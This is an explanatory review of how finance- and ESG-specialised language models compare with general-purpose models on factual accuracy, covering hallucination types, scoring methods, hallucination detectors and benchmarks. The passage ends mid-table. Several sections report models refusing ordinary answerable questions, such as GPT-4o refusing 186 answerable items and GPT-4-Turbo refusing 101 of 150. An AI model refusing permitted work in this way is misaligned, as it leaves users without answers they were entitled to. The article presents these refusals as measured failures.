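# How reliably specialised finance and ESG models answer factual questions, compared with general-purpose models

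## What these models are and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. With further training, it can answer questions, summarise documents and draft reports. GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen are general-purpose models, trained for all subjects. Since 2023, banks, data vendors and university groups have also built specialised models using financial news, company accounts or material on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Companies report on ESG matters such as carbon emissions, workplace injuries and the make-up of the board, and investors ask questions about them.

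People in finance ask these models factual questions, such as what a company earned last year or how much of its electricity came from coal. A wrong answer can be hard to spot because it comes with a currency sign, a plausible figure and a professional tone. Such errors are usually called hallucinations, a term that covers anything in an answer that is false or that the answer's stated source does not support. Many builders of specialised models believe that training a model on the subject makes these errors less common.

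The best-known argument for specialised finance models comes from Bloomberg's researchers. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) cited earlier models for science and medicine as proof that "general models cannot replace them", and reported that their own finance model beat existing models on financial tasks. *Exploring Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (2025) repeats the argument with GPT-4 as the general model, and lists sentiment analysis, numerical reasoning and regulatory documents as areas where finance models often do better. Vendors now use the argument to sell their own models. In *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025) offer the models of their company, Dragon LLM, as a drop-in replacement for general ones. The British company Aveni promotes its FinLLM in *Why Financial Services AI Needs Domain-Specific Models, Not Generic LLMs*,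 arguing that generic models fall behind in regulated work. Aveni cites hallucination rates of 22% to 94% for 26 leading models on a broad knowledge test but gives no FinLLM score for comparison, so the figures don't show that FinLLM does better.

Some of this evidence is not about hallucination. Sentiment analysis means sorting news into good and bad, and a model can be excellent at that and still make up a revenue figure. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) use a similar distinction to argue against the claim. They separate numerical competence (calculating correctly) from numerical discipline (not stating amounts the input doesn't support), and they found that financial training badly damaged one small model's numerical discipline.

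Rankings raise further doubts. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) concludes that finance models "do not reliably dominate" general ones, though it tests them on predicting share-price reactions, not answering questions. *RealFin* (2026) reports that general models took nearly all the top scores on complete financial questions, but finance models took about a fifth of the top scores on versions with information missing. In A-Team Insight's article *Inside Bloomberg’s ASKB Roadmap* (April 2026), Wayne Barlow, Bloomberg's head of Terminal products, describes BloombergGPT as a research model that "is actually not used at all in any of our products".

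### Four ways to specialise

Training from scratch means starting with an untrained model and choosing all the text it learns from. Bloomberg did this for BloombergGPT, which has 50 billion parameters, or weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned. Wu and colleagues gathered 363 billion tokens (word fragments) from Bloomberg's archives and 345 billion from public collections, so about half of the text was financial. Most of the financial text was web pages, and company filings made up only 2% of all the text. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the training cost at $2.67 million and adds that such a model can go out of date quickly, after which someone has to pay to train it again.

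Continued pretraining takes a finished general model, called the base model, and continues its next-word training on raw financial documents. Dragon LLM's suite was trained partly this way. Caillaut and colleagues started from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and trained them on about two million samples, just over half of them financial. They included general text so that the models would not lose their earlier abilities. They also mixed worked questions and answers with the raw documents in a single run, so the effect of continued pretraining cannot be separated from that of fine-tuning in their results.

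Fine-tuning usually costs less and needs far fewer examples, most often instructions paired with the answers the developer wants. Li and Liu used between 1,000 and 3,500 samples. Kang and Liu, in *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance*, tested an early case, FinMA-7B, a general Llama model of 7 billion parameters that its developers had tuned on instructions for five financial tasks. Fine-tuning teaches a model how to answer as well as facts, and the choice of examples matters a lot. Li and Liu's numeracy samples, for example, taught ratios and trends but didn't show when to leave a number out.

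The remaining way leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds financial data, search and checks around it. It usually relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant passages, the software gives them to the model along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them, ideally with a citation for each figure. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) describes a product of this kind, which combines the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra with company data from providers such as Daloopa and PitchBook. OpenAI indexes the data itself so that a banker can trace a figure back to a particular table or passage. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*, notes that Anthropic has had a rival product since July 2025. In *Claude for Financial Services*, Anthropic likewise promises a link from every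 claim to its source.

Bloomberg's assistant ASKB now also draws on a mix of commercial models, open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) and Bloomberg's own small models. According to A-Team Insight, the software can check whether a number in a summary came from the cited source, but Bloomberg publishes no accuracy figures for ASKB.

A product like ASKB is a specialised system whatever model it uses, so a good score for the system is not evidence that financial training improves a model. The distinction between specialised systems and specialised models may also blur, because OpenAI plans to train its models further to find, interpret and use its partners' data. That would make the model inside such a product partly specialised.

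### Closed-book and document-grounded questions

A model answering a closed-book question can use only what it learned in training. In 2023, Kang and Liu asked GPT-4 which company had the stock symbol PERF. It answered Perfumania Holdings, which had left the exchange; the correct answer was Perfect Corp. Such answers are judged on factuality, meaning whether they are true of the world, and they can be wrong because training data becomes outdated.

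A document-grounded question supplies a filing or report and asks for an answer based only on that document. The answer is judged on faithfulness, meaning whether the document supports it. Retrieval turns a closed-book question into a document-grounded one and often improves accuracy substantially. When Kang and Liu gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model passages from Wikipedia, its accuracy rose from 16.5% to 69.3% on stock symbols and from 74.8% to 90.8% on financial acronyms. The acronym result overstates the benefit of retrieval because they had taken the list of acronyms from Wikipedia.

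An answer can be faithful to its source without being factual, and vice versa. Suppose a company reports Scope 2 emissions of 48,000 tonnes for 2023 and corrects the figure to 52,000 a year later. Scope 2 emissions are the greenhouse gases released in generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that a company buys. A model given only the first report that answers "48,000 tonnes" is faithful but factually wrong. If it answers "52,000" from memory, the answer is correct, but the report doesn't support it, and an auditor who checks the citation will find a different number.

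Corrections like this, called restatements, are ordinary in both kinds of document. Filings are the financial statements that public companies must submit to a regulator. In the United States the main ones are the annual 10-K and the quarterly 10-Q, which the Securities and Exchange Commission keeps in its online database, EDGAR. Wu and colleagues describe filings as long, dense with tables and charts, and very different from the text that developers usually train language models on. Sustainability reports cover ESG matters and are less uniform. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), who present a set of questions on these reports in *ESG-Bench*, note that the reports often run to hundreds of pages and mix prose, tables and graphics.

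Tables cause many of the errors. A cell in a financial statement may read "5,641", while the words "in millions" appear only at the top of the page and the year appears in a column heading. If the software that converts the page to text drops either of them, or the search step splits the table, the model gets a number without its unit or year. Reporting periods are also easy to confuse, because a company's fiscal year may end in June. Companies commonly publish two Scope 2 totals for the same year, one based on the average emissions of the local grid and one based on the electricity contracts they have signed. A question that asks only for "Scope 2 emissions" therefore has two correct answers.

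### How an answer can fail

Researchers divide up errors in different ways, but five kinds come up again and again.

- An invented figure appears nowhere in the source. Li and Liu found their fine-tuned models putting the same stock amounts, such as "USD 3.3 billion", into summaries of unrelated texts.
- A figure with the wrong period or unit is a real number in the wrong place. Caillaut and colleagues give a case in which the question was how much cash a company's operations had brought in during fiscal 2023, and the reference answer was $5,641 million. A general Llama model gave $9,108, from the next column, and the finance version of the same model gave "$5,641", a million times too small if read literally.
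- An unsupported inference may contain no number at all. Li and Liu's example is the statement that a company "maintained stable debt levels", where the source gives no ground for it.
- An incomplete answer is true as far as it goes but leaves out something the question asked for, such as one of a company's three emissions targets.
- A wrong "not provided" tells the user that the document lacks information which is in fact there.

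In the cash-flow case, the passage that the models received had lost its column headings, so nothing in it showed which number belonged to 2023. Caillaut and colleagues therefore count both models as wrong, even though one picked the same number as the reference answer. The faithful response would have been to say that the passage did not contain enough information to answer the question.

Researchers call a "not provided" response abstention. It is correct when the information is missing and a failure when the information is there, so Sun and colleagues also class a wrong "not provided" as a hallucination, one of omission. A test has to cover both cases, because a model that replied "not provided" to everything would never invent a figure but would be useless. An incomplete answer is different because every word of it may be true and supported, but it can still mislead an investor.

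### Unequal size and age

Most published comparisons compare a specialised model with well-known general-purpose models of the time. These models differ in much more than financial training. One may have ten times as many parameters as the other or be two years newer, and either difference can outweigh the effect of training on financial text.

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in financial documents, mostly Chinese, and asked models to find them. The task requires close reading of the same sort of material as financial question answering, though it is not question answering itself. Results are given as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are higher when a model catches more of the errors and raises fewer false alarms.

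| Model | Kind | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | general-purpose; base of both finance models | 9.85 |
| Dianjin-R1-7B | finance | 15.81 |
| Fin-R1 | finance | 3.19 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning switched off | general-purpose, newer | 17.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | general-purpose, newer | 39.99 |

Dianjin-R1-7B, a finance model, clearly outperformed the base model it was trained from but scored lower than Qwen3-8B, a newer general-purpose model of about the same size. Fin-R1, trained from the same base as Dianjin-R1-7B, did worse than that base. Qwen3-8B's lead has little to do with finance, since it scored barely above Dianjin-R1-7B when its written-out reasoning was switched off. He and colleagues conclude that the base model largely sets the ceiling for what financial training can achieve. Dragon LLM's developers, who build specialised models themselves, write that such models often become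 obsolete soon after a new generation of general ones appears.

To isolate the effect of specialised training, one can compare the same base model with and without it on the same questions. In Kang and Liu's acronym test, FinMA-7B expanded 30.4% of financial acronyms correctly and GPT-4 82.5%, a gap of 52 points. But GPT-4 was a far stronger model to begin with. FinMA's own base, the first-generation Llama, got 40.5%, so only about 10 points can be attributed to harm from the financial training. Kang and Liu suspect that FinMA had lost some of its general ability to follow instructions, even though they used the prompt format on which its developers had trained it.

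Averages over groups of models can mislead in the same way. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, the finance models as a group predicted returns slightly better than the general ones over one of two time horizons. But over that horizon, the finance model Fino1-14B did worse than its matched general counterpart, Qwen2.5-14B, with all five sets of input tested.

BloombergGPT, the model that made the claim famous, can't be compared with its base model because Bloomberg trained it from scratch and it has none. Where a matched comparison is possible, it shows only what the specialised training did, not which model a bank should use. A bank choosing today can also use a newer general-purpose model, so the unmatched comparison is the relevant one for its decision.

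## How factual errors are counted and detected

Any comparison between a finance model and a general-purpose one depends on how testers decide that an answer is wrong. This is difficult for figures from company accounts, because people write the same amount in many ways, and changing one word can make an amount a thousand times too small.

In this invented example, a filing contains the sentence "Capital expenditures were $1,577 million in 2024, compared with $1,402 million in 2023." (Capital expenditure is what a company spends on long-lasting assets such as buildings and machinery.) Someone asks three models for the 2024 figure, and each answers in the form "Capital expenditures were … in 2024". The first gives "$1.58 billion", which is correct but rounded. The second gives "$1,577 thousand", which has the right digits but the wrong scale. The third gives "$1,402 million", which is the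 2023 figure.

### Matching the number

Exact match, the simplest rule, compares the amount in the answer with the reference answer character by character. Here it rejects all three answers, including the correct one. A looser version that compares only the numbers does worse, because it still rejects the correct answer (1.58 doesn't equal 1,577) and now accepts "$1,577 thousand", which is wrong.

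Numeric tolerance accepts any number close enough to the reference. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, allow a difference of 0.5% either way when their software recalculates a ratio or a margin, to leave room for rounding. Such a tolerance doesn't help if a program compares only the digits, since 1.58 is far from 1,577. It helps once the program has converted both amounts to dollars, because $1.58 billion is only 0.2% above $1,577 million. But tolerance can also accept a wrong answer. If the company had spent $1,572 million the year before, an answer that gave the previous year's figure would fall within 0.5% of the reference and pass as correct.

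Unit-aware matching compares scale and currency as well as digits. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sets out one such rule in full. The program first converts each amount to a base value, so "$1,577 million" becomes 1,577,000,000. It then takes the precision of each amount from its last non-zero digit, which gives the nearest million for "$1,577 million" and the nearest ten million for "$1.58 billion". It rounds both amounts to the coarser precision and accepts the answer if they are equal. If the correct answer is "$1,577 million", an answer of "$1.58 billion" passes because both round to 1,580 million, while "$1,577 thousand" fails because it rounds to 2 million. A separate check treats "$", "USD" and "dollars" as the same unit and rejects an answer with no currency.

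Under this rule, a less precise answer can have a larger error and still pass. If the correct figure is $1,577 million, an answer of "$2 billion" passes because the correct figure rounds to $2 billion, even though the answer is 27% too high. A 0.5% tolerance would reject it.

A program that checks only the amount will accept "Capital expenditures were $1,577 million in 2023", which has the right amount but the wrong year. Guo and colleagues try to prevent this with software that extracts the value, unit, period and company together and compares all four with the table.

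Word overlap compares the answer's wording with the source's. A common version takes every run of three words in the answer and counts how many also occur in the source. Each answer in the example has five such runs. The correct answer ranks last because it shares only one run with the filing ("Capital expenditures were"), while the answer with the wrong scale shares two and the answer with the wrong year shares three.

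| Method | "$1.58 billion" (correct) | "$1,577 thousand" (wrong scale) | "$1,402 million" (wrong year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, whole amount | fails | fails | fails |
| Exact match, digits only | fails | passes | fails |
| 0.5% tolerance, digits only | fails | passes | fails |
| 0.5% tolerance, after conversion to dollars | passes | fails | fails |
| Unit-aware matching | passes | fails | fails |
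| Word overlap with the filing | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Careful human or model judge with the filing | passes | fails | fails |

A model's score can depend heavily on the rule used to count errors. Zhang and colleagues hid one figure at a time in the text of 453 large American companies' annual reports and asked general-purpose models to restore it from the tables and surrounding sentences. On 2,406 hidden figures, Claude Sonnet 4 got 95.6% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9%, GPT-4.1 89.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 37.0%. Many of Llama's errors were errors of scale, such as "$150" for "$150 million". Zhang and colleagues calculate that correcting these errors would raise its accuracy to 57.7%.

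The scores of the three leading models are probably slightly too high. To ensure that each question had an answer, Zhang and colleagues kept only the figures that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had all classified as answerable, then tested the same models on them. They acknowledge that this filter may have removed the hardest cases.

In one case from Zhang and colleagues, models derived a wrong figure entirely from real ones. A property fund had paid $20.2 million for a 90% stake in a venture, which bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. With the $20.2 million hidden, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of the purchase price, because they overlooked the mortgage that covered most of that price. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the mortgage from a table elsewhere in the report, subtracted it and got the right figure. Zhang and colleagues count the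 $55.9 million as a hallucination. Li and Liu, who sort invented numbers into three levels, would more likely call it a failure of numerical competence, since the models calculated wrongly from amounts in the report.

### People and language models as judges

Matching rules work only when the answer is a single number. For a paragraph about a company's debts, someone has to read the source and decide whether it supports the answer. Readers disagree, so researchers usually have several people label the same answers and report how well they agree. The best-known measure is Cohen's kappa:

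κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers two people agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Kappa can be low even when the labelling is careful, if almost all the answers deserve the same label. Suppose two people each call 90% of answers faithful, and they agree on 90% of them. Chance alone would produce agreement on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. For this reason, *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and would give 0.88 in this example.

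Published scores for agreement between annotators in finance are mostly high. Zhang and colleagues found agreement of 0.905, on a version of kappa for more than two people, when annotators judged whether a hidden figure could be worked out from the report. Guo and colleagues found agreement of 0.83 among three finance experts who labelled the individual claims in 1,200 answers.

*FinReflectKG* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) can't report how often its annotators agreed, because only one person labelled each answer. The nine annotators were AI researchers and engineers with some experience of finance, and they had strict written rules on units. An answer failed if it left out "million" where the source had it, or added it where the source didn't.

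Human labels are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a language model to judge answers. Kumar and colleagues gave a general-purpose Qwen model the filing page, the question and the answer, and asked it for a score from 1 to 5. Answers that scored above a cut-off counted as "grounded", meaning supported by the source. Guo and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with their experts' labels on 200 answers, and the two agreed in 94.1% of cases. Of the twelve disagreements, four involved restated figures and five involved hedged wording in companies' risk descriptions.

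How well a judge detects errors depends heavily on what it can compare the answer with. A judge marking a test usually has the correct answer, and comparing two short texts is easy. Software that checks answers for a bank's customers has only the source documents. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) measured the difference on financial texts that had been altered to mislead. Models were substantially better at spotting the alterations when they could compare the altered text with the original.

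### PHANTOM and its flaws

A hallucination detector does this checking without an answer key. Before the model's answer reaches the user, the detector checks whether the source supports it. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for detectors built from American financial filings, and *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) later audited that test.

PHANTOM draws on four kinds of filing: the 10-K, which is an annual report; the 8-K, which announces a major event such as a merger; the 497K, which summarises a mutual fund for investors; and the DEF 14A, which sets out what shareholders will vote on. Ji and colleagues cut the filings into passages of about 500 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model, then generated both a faithful and a hallucinated answer to each question, and human experts checked some of the results. To imitate real documents, the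 researchers surrounded each passage with more text from real filings, up to 30,000 tokens, and placed the evidence at the beginning, middle or end.

Detectors did worse as the surrounding text grew longer, and models without special training had severe difficulty detecting errors. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on data like PHANTOM's substantially improved its detection.

Thrift (2026) reports some of the scores in a vendor blog post, *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*. The best F1 was 91.6, for Llama-3.3-70B, while Qwen2.5-7B scored barely above chance. These figures need some caution because the post is a second-hand account and omits one of the four kinds of filing. Llama was also judging answers it had written itself, which Thrift rightly identifies as a problem with the top score.

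Chen and colleagues found a more basic flaw in PHANTOM: its hallucinated answers are much longer than its faithful ones. Across 15,443 pairs of answers, each pair to the same question about the same text, the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. The shortest hallucinated answer had 28 words, while half of the faithful answers had 25 or fewer. A program could therefore call every answer of 28 words or more a hallucination and be right at least 75% of the time without reading the filing. This makes the benefit of fine-tuning on PHANTOM hard to interpret, because a model trained on these pairs may partly learn to associate length with hallucination.

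Word overlap also separates faithful answers from hallucinated ones, though less reliably than the averages suggest. In the typical faithful answer, 55% of three-word runs appear in the filing, compared with 34% in the typical hallucinated one. But a quarter of the faithful answers score 15% or less because they paraphrase heavily. Requiring a minimum overlap score would reject many of these, just as it would reject "$1.58 billion" in the invented example.

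### Misses by type of error

Ji and colleagues class 81.3% of PHANTOM's hallucinations as misrepresentations of the source. To find out which errors a detector misses, Chen and colleagues generated new hallucinations in nine categories, including wrong names, wrong numbers, wrong dates, made-up regulations and faulty reasoning. After a separate check that each answer was a hallucination of the intended kind, they ran a language-model detector on about 4,086 answers.

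The detector was 80.2% accurate at classifying answers as hallucinated or not, but it identified the correct type of hallucination in only 44.7% of cases. Its misses varied widely by type.

| Type of hallucination | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Regulatory | 5.3% |
| Numerical | 6.8% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Wrong name or entity | 17.6% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Reasoning error | 38.2% |
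| PHANTOM's original style | 46.8% |

The detector's 80.2% accuracy is lower than the 89% that a program would have scored by flagging every answer, since 3,654 of the 4,085 answers in the detailed analysis were hallucinations. Such a program would be useless in a bank, so accuracy is a poor measure for a test in which most answers are hallucinations. The miss rates are more informative. Together, they imply that the detector missed about 22% of the hallucinations and raised very few false alarms.

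Chen and colleagues then rewrote the detector's instructions so that it first decides whether an answer is hallucinated and then names the type. Accuracy on the yes-or-no question rose to 95.6%. However, they describe the new detector as checking each answer against the question, the source and the correct answer. A deployed detector would not have the correct answer, so the 95.6% is not an estimate of how well the method would work in practice.

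It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the answer key, since Chen and colleagues don't say whether the original detector had it too. They also don't name the model behind either version, and they measured the improvement on the same examples that guided the redesign. Their results for wrong dates are inconsistent, with the original detector scoring 100% accuracy in one table and missing 11.1% in another.

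They also found that the length of the text made no difference to how often the original detector missed a hallucination, whereas Ji and colleagues had found that longer texts made detection harder. The detector also caught small edits more reliably than large rewrites. Both findings are odd for a detector that has to search a long filing, but they would make sense if it had access to the correct answer, because it could then spot a changed number without searching. Guo and colleagues' detector, which checks claims against retrieved evidence, is instead weaker on small errors, and catches only 71.4% of wrong figures that lie within 5% of the true value.

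### Detectors trained on finance

A detector can be a specialised model, so these tests give some evidence of whether financial training makes models more accurate at checking answers, though not necessarily at writing them.

Cho and colleagues, from the Korean university KAIST and KakaoBank, tested detectors on conversations, where a customer may ask "and for the second loan?" and the answer makes sense only in light of earlier turns. They had GPT-4o write both sides of 202 dialogues based on documents from Korea's financial regulator and its consumer agency. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then inserted errors by changing a few words, such as a number, a qualifier or a financial term. Other errors were refusals to answer despite available evidence, or answers given without it. After human review, the test had 404 faithful and 404 hallucinated items.

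Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, was the best detector on the yes-or-no question, with an F1 of 86.0. Models built mainly for Korean did no better than general-purpose models of similar size. The Korean-focused EXAONE-4.0-32B scored 72.8, and the general-purpose Qwen3-32B scored 73.2.

Training on the task itself had a much larger effect. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,624 examples to sort answers into four classes: faithful, hallucinated, rightly refused and wrongly refused. Its accuracy rose from 68.8% to 89.6%, above GPT-5's 85.5%. This is a matched comparison, and the training and test documents came from different institutions. But the same procedure produced the training and test errors, so the model may have learned to recognise the kind of mistakes GPT-4o inserts. When the training examples gave only the correct label, without a short explanation, accuracy reached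 only 82.2%, below GPT-5's.

Guo and colleagues also found that some financial training improves general-purpose detectors. One detector's F1 rose from 76.3 to 81.7 after further training on 500 financial examples, and another's rose from 72.8 to 79.4 after training on 1,000. Their own detector, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on GPT-4o's labels, scored 91.4, while GPT-4o scored 95.0. On this test, the specialised model was slightly less accurate than GPT-4o but much cheaper, at $0.003 a question instead of $0.047.

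By contrast, Kumar and colleagues found that two general-purpose models scored higher than a finance-tuned detector, though the comparison was not matched. Their test, FinReflectKG-HalluBench, has 755 questions and answers that a large Qwen model wrote from the annual reports of 57 American companies. Lynx-8B, which they describe as fine-tuned for financial tasks, scored an F1 of 83.1, against 86.3 for the general-purpose Qwen judge, a model about 30 times its size. The judge was marking answers from the same Qwen model, but GPT-OSS-120B, an unrelated general-purpose model, also scored higher than Lynx-8B, at 84.9.

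All of these F1 scores are close to what a detector could get with no skill. F1 here measures how well a detector recognises grounded answers, and because 513 of the 755 answers are grounded, a program that called every answer grounded would score about 81. Kumar and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing or for calling every answer grounded. On that measure Lynx scored 0.37 and the Qwen judge 0.51, a wider gap than on F1.

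Kumar and colleagues then gave the detectors facts from a knowledge graph, which made detection worse. A knowledge graph stores facts as short triplets, for example a company, the words "capital expenditures" and an amount with its year. Software had extracted these triplets from the filings, and nobody had corrected its mistakes. When the Qwen judge was given the triplets alongside the text, its verdict changed on 113 answers, for the better in 20 cases and for the worse in 93. Its correlation score fell from 0.51 to 0.21. Judges tended to rely on the structured triplets even where the filing's text contradicted them. Adding structured financial data to a specialised system can therefore make the checking worse if the data contains errors.

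### What a hallucination rate measures

A hallucination rate is the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make one, and researchers define both differently. FinGround, a system developed by Guo and colleagues, splits an answer into separate claims, labels each one supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and rewrites any that are not supported. The rate is the share of claims that are contradicted or unverifiable. On FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from earnings reports, FinGround's rate was 3.6%, compared with 18.6% for GPT-4o with ordinary search.

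FinGround and GPT-4o had similar accuracy on the same questions, at 75.1% and 73.4%. Given FinGround's search results, GPT-4o reached 75.8%, but its hallucination rate was still 11.3%. A system can therefore have a hallucination rate below 4% and get a quarter of its answers wrong. The filing may support every statement in an answer that uses the wrong line or doesn't address the question.

A system can also keep its hallucination rate low by making fewer statements. When one version of FinGround deleted statements that failed verification instead of rewriting them, the hallucination rate stayed at 3.6%, but accuracy fell to 70.2%.

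An error rate per claim also looks smaller than an error rate per answer. Guo and colleagues' experts labelled answers that contain about four claims each. If 3.6% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, about 14% of such answers contain at least one error.

Refusals make an even bigger difference. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answer 404 questions in their own words, with no errors deliberately inserted, and used GPT-5-mini to label the results.

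| Error | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, unsupported or irrelevant content | 14 (3.5%) | 21 (5.2%) |
| Refused although the evidence was there | 186 | 3 |
| Answered although the evidence was missing | 14 | 44 |
| All types | 214 (53%) | 68 (17%) |

GPT-4o hallucinates less than Gemini when only the content of answers is counted, but about three times as often when refusals are included. Neither count is wrong, so someone comparing a finance model that often refuses to answer with a general one that rarely does could get either result by choosing the definition. Subtracting marks for wrong answers would change the comparison again.

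The share of hallucinations in a detector test depends on how the test was built, so it doesn't measure how often models hallucinate. Cho and colleagues set it at 50% in their main test, and it is 89% in the audit of PHANTOM because Chen and colleagues set out to produce errors. Kumar and colleagues' 32% comes from pages they selected because an automatic check had found a problem there. They also rejected answers whose supporting triplet was wrong, even if the answer itself might be right.

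An error rate is useful for comparing two models if both answered the same questions and the testers counted the same unit and treated refusals the same way. It is much less useful for predicting what users will encounter. The figure that comes closest to showing this is from a Korean financial service already in use, where human assessors checked 2,265 answers. Cho and colleagues estimate from a partial inspection that about 21.9% were hallucinations. Of the 224 that experts confirmed, 73 were made-up details and 65 were answers to questions that the retrieved documents didn't cover. Only 22 were wrong numbers, so a scoring method that checks only figures would have missed about nine-tenths of the confirmed hallucinations.

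## Benchmarks that rank finance models against general ones

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers. Anyone can run a new model on it and compare the score with earlier ones, so most published rankings of finance models against general-purpose models come from benchmarks. In 2023 a finance model ranked first in the best-known comparison, but in the 2026 rankings finance models score well below the leading general-purpose models and sometimes below general-purpose models of their own size.

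### How BloombergGPT's lead disappeared

Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three general-purpose models: GPT-NeoX (smaller), OPT-66B (slightly larger) and BLOOM-176B (three and a half times as many parameters). They chose these three partly because they could access them. They couldn't run GPT-3, so they quoted its published scores where they found any, but their financial results include no GPT-3 scores.

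Only one of the five public financial tasks, ConvFinQA, involves answering factual questions. The questions form conversations about large American companies' earnings reports, and each answer requires a calculation from a table or passage and may depend on earlier turns. BloombergGPT got 43.4% right, BLOOM 36.3%, GPT-NeoX 30.1% and OPT 27.9%. The other four tasks involved classifying sentiment, classifying headlines and identifying names. BloombergGPT's biggest lead was on Bloomberg's own sentiment tests, where it averaged 62.5, compared with 35.8 for the next-best model, so much of its reputation comes from tasks other than answering questions.

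BloombergGPT's lead on ConvFinQA may have come from the company filings in its training data. It was better than the other models at predicting unseen financial text of every kind, and the gap was widest for filings. Wu and colleagues think the gap was widest there because filings are usually PDFs, which existing collections of training text had left out. On closed-book questions, BloombergGPT had no advantage over GPT-3, an older model. It averaged 39.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, while GPT-3 averaged 43.9%. GPT-3 also led by 48.8% to 46.4% in the group of subjects that includes finance and accounting.

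Newer general-purpose models score far higher than BloombergGPT on ConvFinQA. *FINESSE-Bench* (Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 31 recent models. Qwen3-8B, with less than a sixth of BloombergGPT's parameters, scored 84.3% on ConvFinQA, and GPT-5.2 scored 91.9%. However, Wu and colleagues required an exact match and didn't prompt models to write out their reasoning, while Stanishevskii and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to grade the answers. Some of the questions may also have been in the newer models' training data. Together, these differences probably explain only part of the gap of more than 40 points.

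### Facts from memory and facts from filings

Kang and Liu tested closed-book knowledge more directly. The finance model FinMA-7B did worse than its base model on acronyms, stock symbols and financial terms. It matched 7.4% of stock symbols to the right company, compared with 14.3% for the base model. Kang and Liu also asked the models to explain 160 obscure financial terms, which they chose for their low online readership, and used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. About 26% of FinMA's claims were correct, compared with 46% of the base model's.

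Adding worked examples to the prompt helped the base model more than it helped FinMA, and the gap on acronyms grew from 10 points to 18. This fits Kang and Liu's suspicion that FinMA had become worse at following instructions, since such a model would also benefit less from examples.

GPT-4 declined to answer 42.3% of the stock symbol questions and scored 90.4% on the rest. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score falls to about 52%, which is still far above FinMA's.

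For facts such as share prices, access to data matters much more than what a model learned in training. The small models failed completely when Kang and Liu asked them for past closing prices. Llama 2 7B never gave the exact price, and its answers were wrong by more than $6,300 on average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 declined every price question. Kang and Liu then asked the small Llama models to write the command that fetches a price from a data service, and after a single example every command was correct.

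Filings raise a similar problem, because a model has to find the right page before it can answer. Patronus AI's *FinanceBench*, released in 2023, has 10,231 questions about 40 American public companies. Its researchers checked models' answers to 150 of them by hand. When GPT-4-Turbo relied on a search across all the filings, it answered wrongly or refused on 81% of those 150 questions.

Most of those failures were refusals. GPT-4-Turbo answered 29 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and refused to answer 101. Llama 2, using the same search, also answered 29 correctly, so its accuracy was the same, but it gave 104 wrong answers, about five times as many as GPT-4-Turbo.

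The search step caused many of the failures. GPT-4-Turbo got 79% right when it received the whole filing and 85% when it received only the pages with the evidence. Its accuracy on whole filings fell to 25% when the question came before the filing instead of after it. All the models in this first round were general-purpose, so the 81% is evidence of how hard the task was in 2023 but not of whether financial training helps.

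Researchers were still using FinanceBench in 2026, by then also to test the software around a model. *AgenticRAG* (2026), a study of search in company documents, uses the 150 checked questions because the filings are long, averaging 143 pages. *Bad Genius* (2026) uses FinanceBench to compare methods for automatically improving the software around GPT-5.4. In both studies, the score measures the model and its software together. The small number of questions also makes scores imprecise. A score of 79% on 150 questions has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points either way.

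### Questions from real users

*BizFinBench.v2* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent ranking, with 28,860 questions about the Chinese and American stock markets. The questions draw on those that investors had put to a financial platform, and keep some of the users' typing errors and irrelevant details. Staff with at least five years' experience screened the questions, and six senior experts then checked them. The benchmark tests 21 models, four of them built for finance, and two outside experts also answered questions. The table gives the percentage each got right on the nine tasks that have a correct answer.

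| Task | GPT-5 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-32B | Dianjin-R1-32B (finance) | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the event behind a sudden price move | 54.2 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 54.2 | 92.6 |
| Answer follow-up questions in a long conversation | 90.8 | 87.9 | 80.9 | 70.7 | 98.0 |
| Judge whether stated figures are accurate | 68.3 | 68.0 | 40.0 | 40.9 | 94.5 |
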